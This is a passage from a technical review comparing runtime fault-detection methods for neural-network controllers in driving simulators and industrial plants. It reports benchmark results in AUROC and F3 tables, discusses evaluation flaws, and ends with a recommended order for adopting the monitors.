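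Danesh and Fern started each fault at a random time, but this does not completely solve the problem because they calculated the AUROC within each run, where the faulty samples still always come after the healthy ones. A plant test can have the same flaw if the engineer always injects faults after a planned increase in production. Simulating the increase with and without the fault solves this.

### Why CUSUM scored near chance

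CUSUM's score of 0.495 probably reflects how the benchmark used it more than a weakness in the method. CUSUM needs a healthy signal to have a constant average, but readings move far from their average during a landing, so the sum can grow as much in a healthy run as in a faulty one. The benchmark's formula also counts only deviations above the reference value, so it misses faults that lower the signal.

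AUROC is also a poor measure for this detector because it compares individual values of the sum and doesn't account for when the sum first crosses its threshold.

Danesh and Fern used a CUSUM differently, to decide when a learned model's prediction errors were large enough for an alarm. The predictions already account for most normal movement, so the remaining errors suit a CUSUM better. Bin Shams and colleagues also used CUSUMs to detect three Tennessee Eastman faults that ordinary PCA missed.

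Even so, the lander result is a reason for caution about applying a CUSUM to raw readings in a plant that often changes mode. Aljaafari and colleagues found a similar problem with two more advanced change-detection methods. The methods' AUROCs for noisy observations were 0.67 to 0.78 on a pole-balancing task, but only 0.51 to 0.53 on a moving robot arm.

### Attribution compared with other monitors in a simulated car

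The closest measured comparison is *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, which tested three kinds of monitor on 265 failures of a steering network in a driving simulator. The first, ThirdEye, is the attribution monitor described earlier. The second, SelfOracle, raises a warning when its autoencoder cannot reconstruct the camera image. The third is an ensemble of separately trained steering networks, which raises a warning when the networks disagree.

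The table gives F3 scores out of 100. F3 combines precision and recall but gives recall much more weight.

| Cause of failure | ThirdEye | SelfOracle | Five-network ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather or darkness | 66 | 92 | 87 |
| Milder weather | 47 | 76 | 89 |
| Faulty steering network | 84 | 57 | 93 |
| Average | 66 | 75 | 90 |

Attribution did better than the autoencoder only when the steering network itself was faulty. This fits the earlier argument that attribution can add information when a controller's weights change, but not when only its inputs do. However, comparing the faulty network's outputs with the original's on stored images would probably have revealed the difference before the car moved.

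In the original study by Stocco and colleagues, ThirdEye predicted 30% more failures than SelfOracle. In the later comparison, which adjusted the length of the warning window to each simulation's frame rate, SelfOracle did better overall than ThirdEye.

The thresholds also differed, because the researchers chose the best setting for each method after seeing the results. The intended false alarm rate was 5% for ThirdEye, 1% for SelfOracle and 0.1% for the ensemble. ThirdEye did worse than the ensemble even though its threshold was meant to allow 50 times as many false alarms. On average, only 24% of ThirdEye's warnings were correct.

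F3 also penalizes false alarms only lightly. If a quarter of the test windows came before a failure, an alarm that sounded in every window would score 77, which is higher than ThirdEye's average, even though a plant operator would soon switch it off.

ThirdEye took about 105 times as long per image as the ensemble because it averages many gradients over a whole image. A plant controller with 52 inputs would avoid most of that extra time.

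### Whether internal signals improve the monitor

In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested directly whether access to a network's activations improves a monitor. They trained small classifiers on a driving network's activations, on ordinary signals or on both to predict when the network would make a large error. For the route planner, the ordinary signals were the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned path.

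| Error to predict | Activations | Ordinary signals | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate lane map | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |
| Planned path more than 2 metres from the human driver's, on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Planned path touches the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

The values are AUROCs. Adding activations to the ordinary signals did not clearly improve the results in any of these tests, even for the road boundary, which the monitor could not observe.

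Comparing the activations with fewer ordinary signals would have suggested the opposite. In a related test that also counted collisions, the activations scored 0.844, higher than the car's motion and command (0.753) or the planned path and command (0.815). Combining all three ordinary signals scored 0.900. An attribution monitor may therefore outperform one simple monitor and still add nothing to several combined.

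Advani and colleagues also found that a monitor can score well just by detecting the operating mode. Large errors in the car's final direction were much more common in turns, so the driving command alone predicted them with an AUROC of 0.795. Within sharp turns, every monitor performed close to chance. A plant engineer should therefore calculate results separately for each product grade or load.

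These tests used recorded driving, where the network's plan did not affect what happened next. The monitors also learned from thousands of labelled examples, including more failures than a well-run plant would have.

Work on robots shows that how a monitor reads activations can affect how many failures it catches and how soon. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a monitor that used named internal features caught 99% of failures with 3% false alarms, while one that used raw activations caught 95% with 6%. The median alarm from the first monitor came 10 steps after the failure began, compared with 25 steps for the second. But their AUROCs were almost identical, at 0.991 and 0.988. Both monitors needed access to the policy's internals. Results were weaker on a physical robot, where the best monitor chosen in advance caught 8 of 11 failures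 on a stove task and raised one false alarm in 8 successful attempts.

### The missing comparison with an observer

No study appears to have directly compared attribution monitoring with observer-based detection on a learned plant controller. Researchers have studied the two approaches separately. Bezold and colleagues applied attribution to the commands of a compressed-air controller but did not test the controller with faults.

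*Runtime Monitoring and Fault Detection for Neural Network-Controlled Systems* (Lan, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) builds an observer around a neural-network controller but does not compare it with attribution. At each step, the observer calculates upper and lower bounds on the system's state. It then calculates the range of commands the network could give for any state within those bounds, and the range in which the next measurements should fall. A command or measurement outside its range indicates a fault.

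The observer was tested on simulated cruise control, in which a small network keeps a safe distance from the car in front. It detected an oscillating error in the actuator that pushed the command outside the calculated range. A simpler calculation missed the fault because it gave a wider range.

The next test added errors to the position or speed reported by the car in front. The command stayed within its range, so checking the command alone missed the fault. The measured distance between the cars fell outside its predicted range, which revealed the fault. Calculating the bounds on the network's command took about 6 milliseconds per step.

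This observer gives no false alarms if the model is correct and the noise stays within its assumed limits. That is a strong condition, since the simulation assumed measurement noise of at most 0.001. Lan and colleagues showed a single example of each fault, without detection rates or a range of severities. Like attribution, the method needs the network's weights, so the same simulation would be convenient for comparing the two.

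### Which monitor suits which fault

The table lists results for faults in a controlled plant. D marks a result derived from the example plant, and M marks a published measurement. The measurements come from different systems, so they are not directly comparable.

| Method | Biased sensor | Weak or stuck actuator | Unmeasured process change | Lost controller weight | Assumes | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
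| Parity check | Detects, but cannot tell which of two sensors is wrong (D) | Misses (D) | Misses (D) | Misses (D) | Healthy sensors agree | Logs |
| Observer or plant-model residual | Detects, and isolates with a duplicate sensor (D) | Detects, but confuses it with a process change (D) | Detects (D); AUROC 0.927 for a large change and 0.608 for a small one (M) | Misses (D) | Accurate plant model, measured disturbances | Logs and a plant model |
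| T² on raw inputs | Detects if duplicate sensors disagree, but does not isolate (D) | Misses half strength (D); AUROC 0.889 for a stuck engine (M) | Misses a small change (D) | Misses (D) | Stable healthy inputs in each mode | Logs |
| Checksum and replay | Misses (D) | Misses (D) | Misses (D) | Detects, and isolates to the controller (D) | Correct trusted copy, varied stored inputs | Running weights and a trusted copy |
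| Attribution of the command | Detects and ranks the sensor first if the controller uses it (D) | Misses half strength (D) | Misses a small change (D) | Detects and identifies the input when that input is active (D); 95% recall and 43% precision for faulty steering networks (M) | Stable healthy scores in each mode | Copy of the running controller |
| Distance on activations | Depends on whether hidden units keep the sensors separate (D) | Misses half strength (D) | Misses a small change (D) | Misses unless it also checks the inputs (D) | Stable healthy activations in each mode | Controller activations |
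| Learned anomaly detector, ranked by raw errors | Detects 66% of sensor and actuator manipulations, with the right variable in the top ten for 68% of those (M) | Included in the sensor figures (M) | Cannot name an unmeasured cause (D) | No measurement found | Healthy data from every mode | Logs |
| Test pulse | Misses a bias but reveals a frozen sensor (D) | Detects and isolates (D) | Rules out the actuator (D) | Misses (D) | Nothing else changes during the test | Permission to disturb the plant |

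The only measurement in the attribution row comes from a simulated car. The other entries in that row describe what should happen in a small, nearly linear plant. They don't estimate how often it would happen in a refinery.

### A recommended order of adoption

An engineer with access to the controller could add the monitors in this order:

1. Run a checksum and a replay after every software update and then every hour. They cause almost no false alarms.
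2. Add parity checks for duplicate sensors, and compare each valve's command with its measured position where the plant records it.
3. Build a residual from a plant model and add up small deviations with a CUSUM. If there is no reliable model, use dynamic PCA.
4. Prepare test pulses or small setpoint changes for the important valves. Use them when an alarm has several possible causes.
5. Record attribution scores without an alarm. After another monitor detects a fault, use them to trace an unusual command back to a sensor reading.
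6. Turn on an attribution alarm only if it finds additional faults in the simulated test without raising the total false alarm rate.
7. Consider monitoring activations last, and save patching for when a replay fails.

Access to the controller may change the order in which an engineer tries the monitors. If the vendor does not release the controller's weights, the engineer has to start with the parity checks and ask the vendor to run the replay. The case for trying internal monitoring early is stronger if the controller uses camera images, because an engineer cannot easily write a parity check or a plant model for an image.
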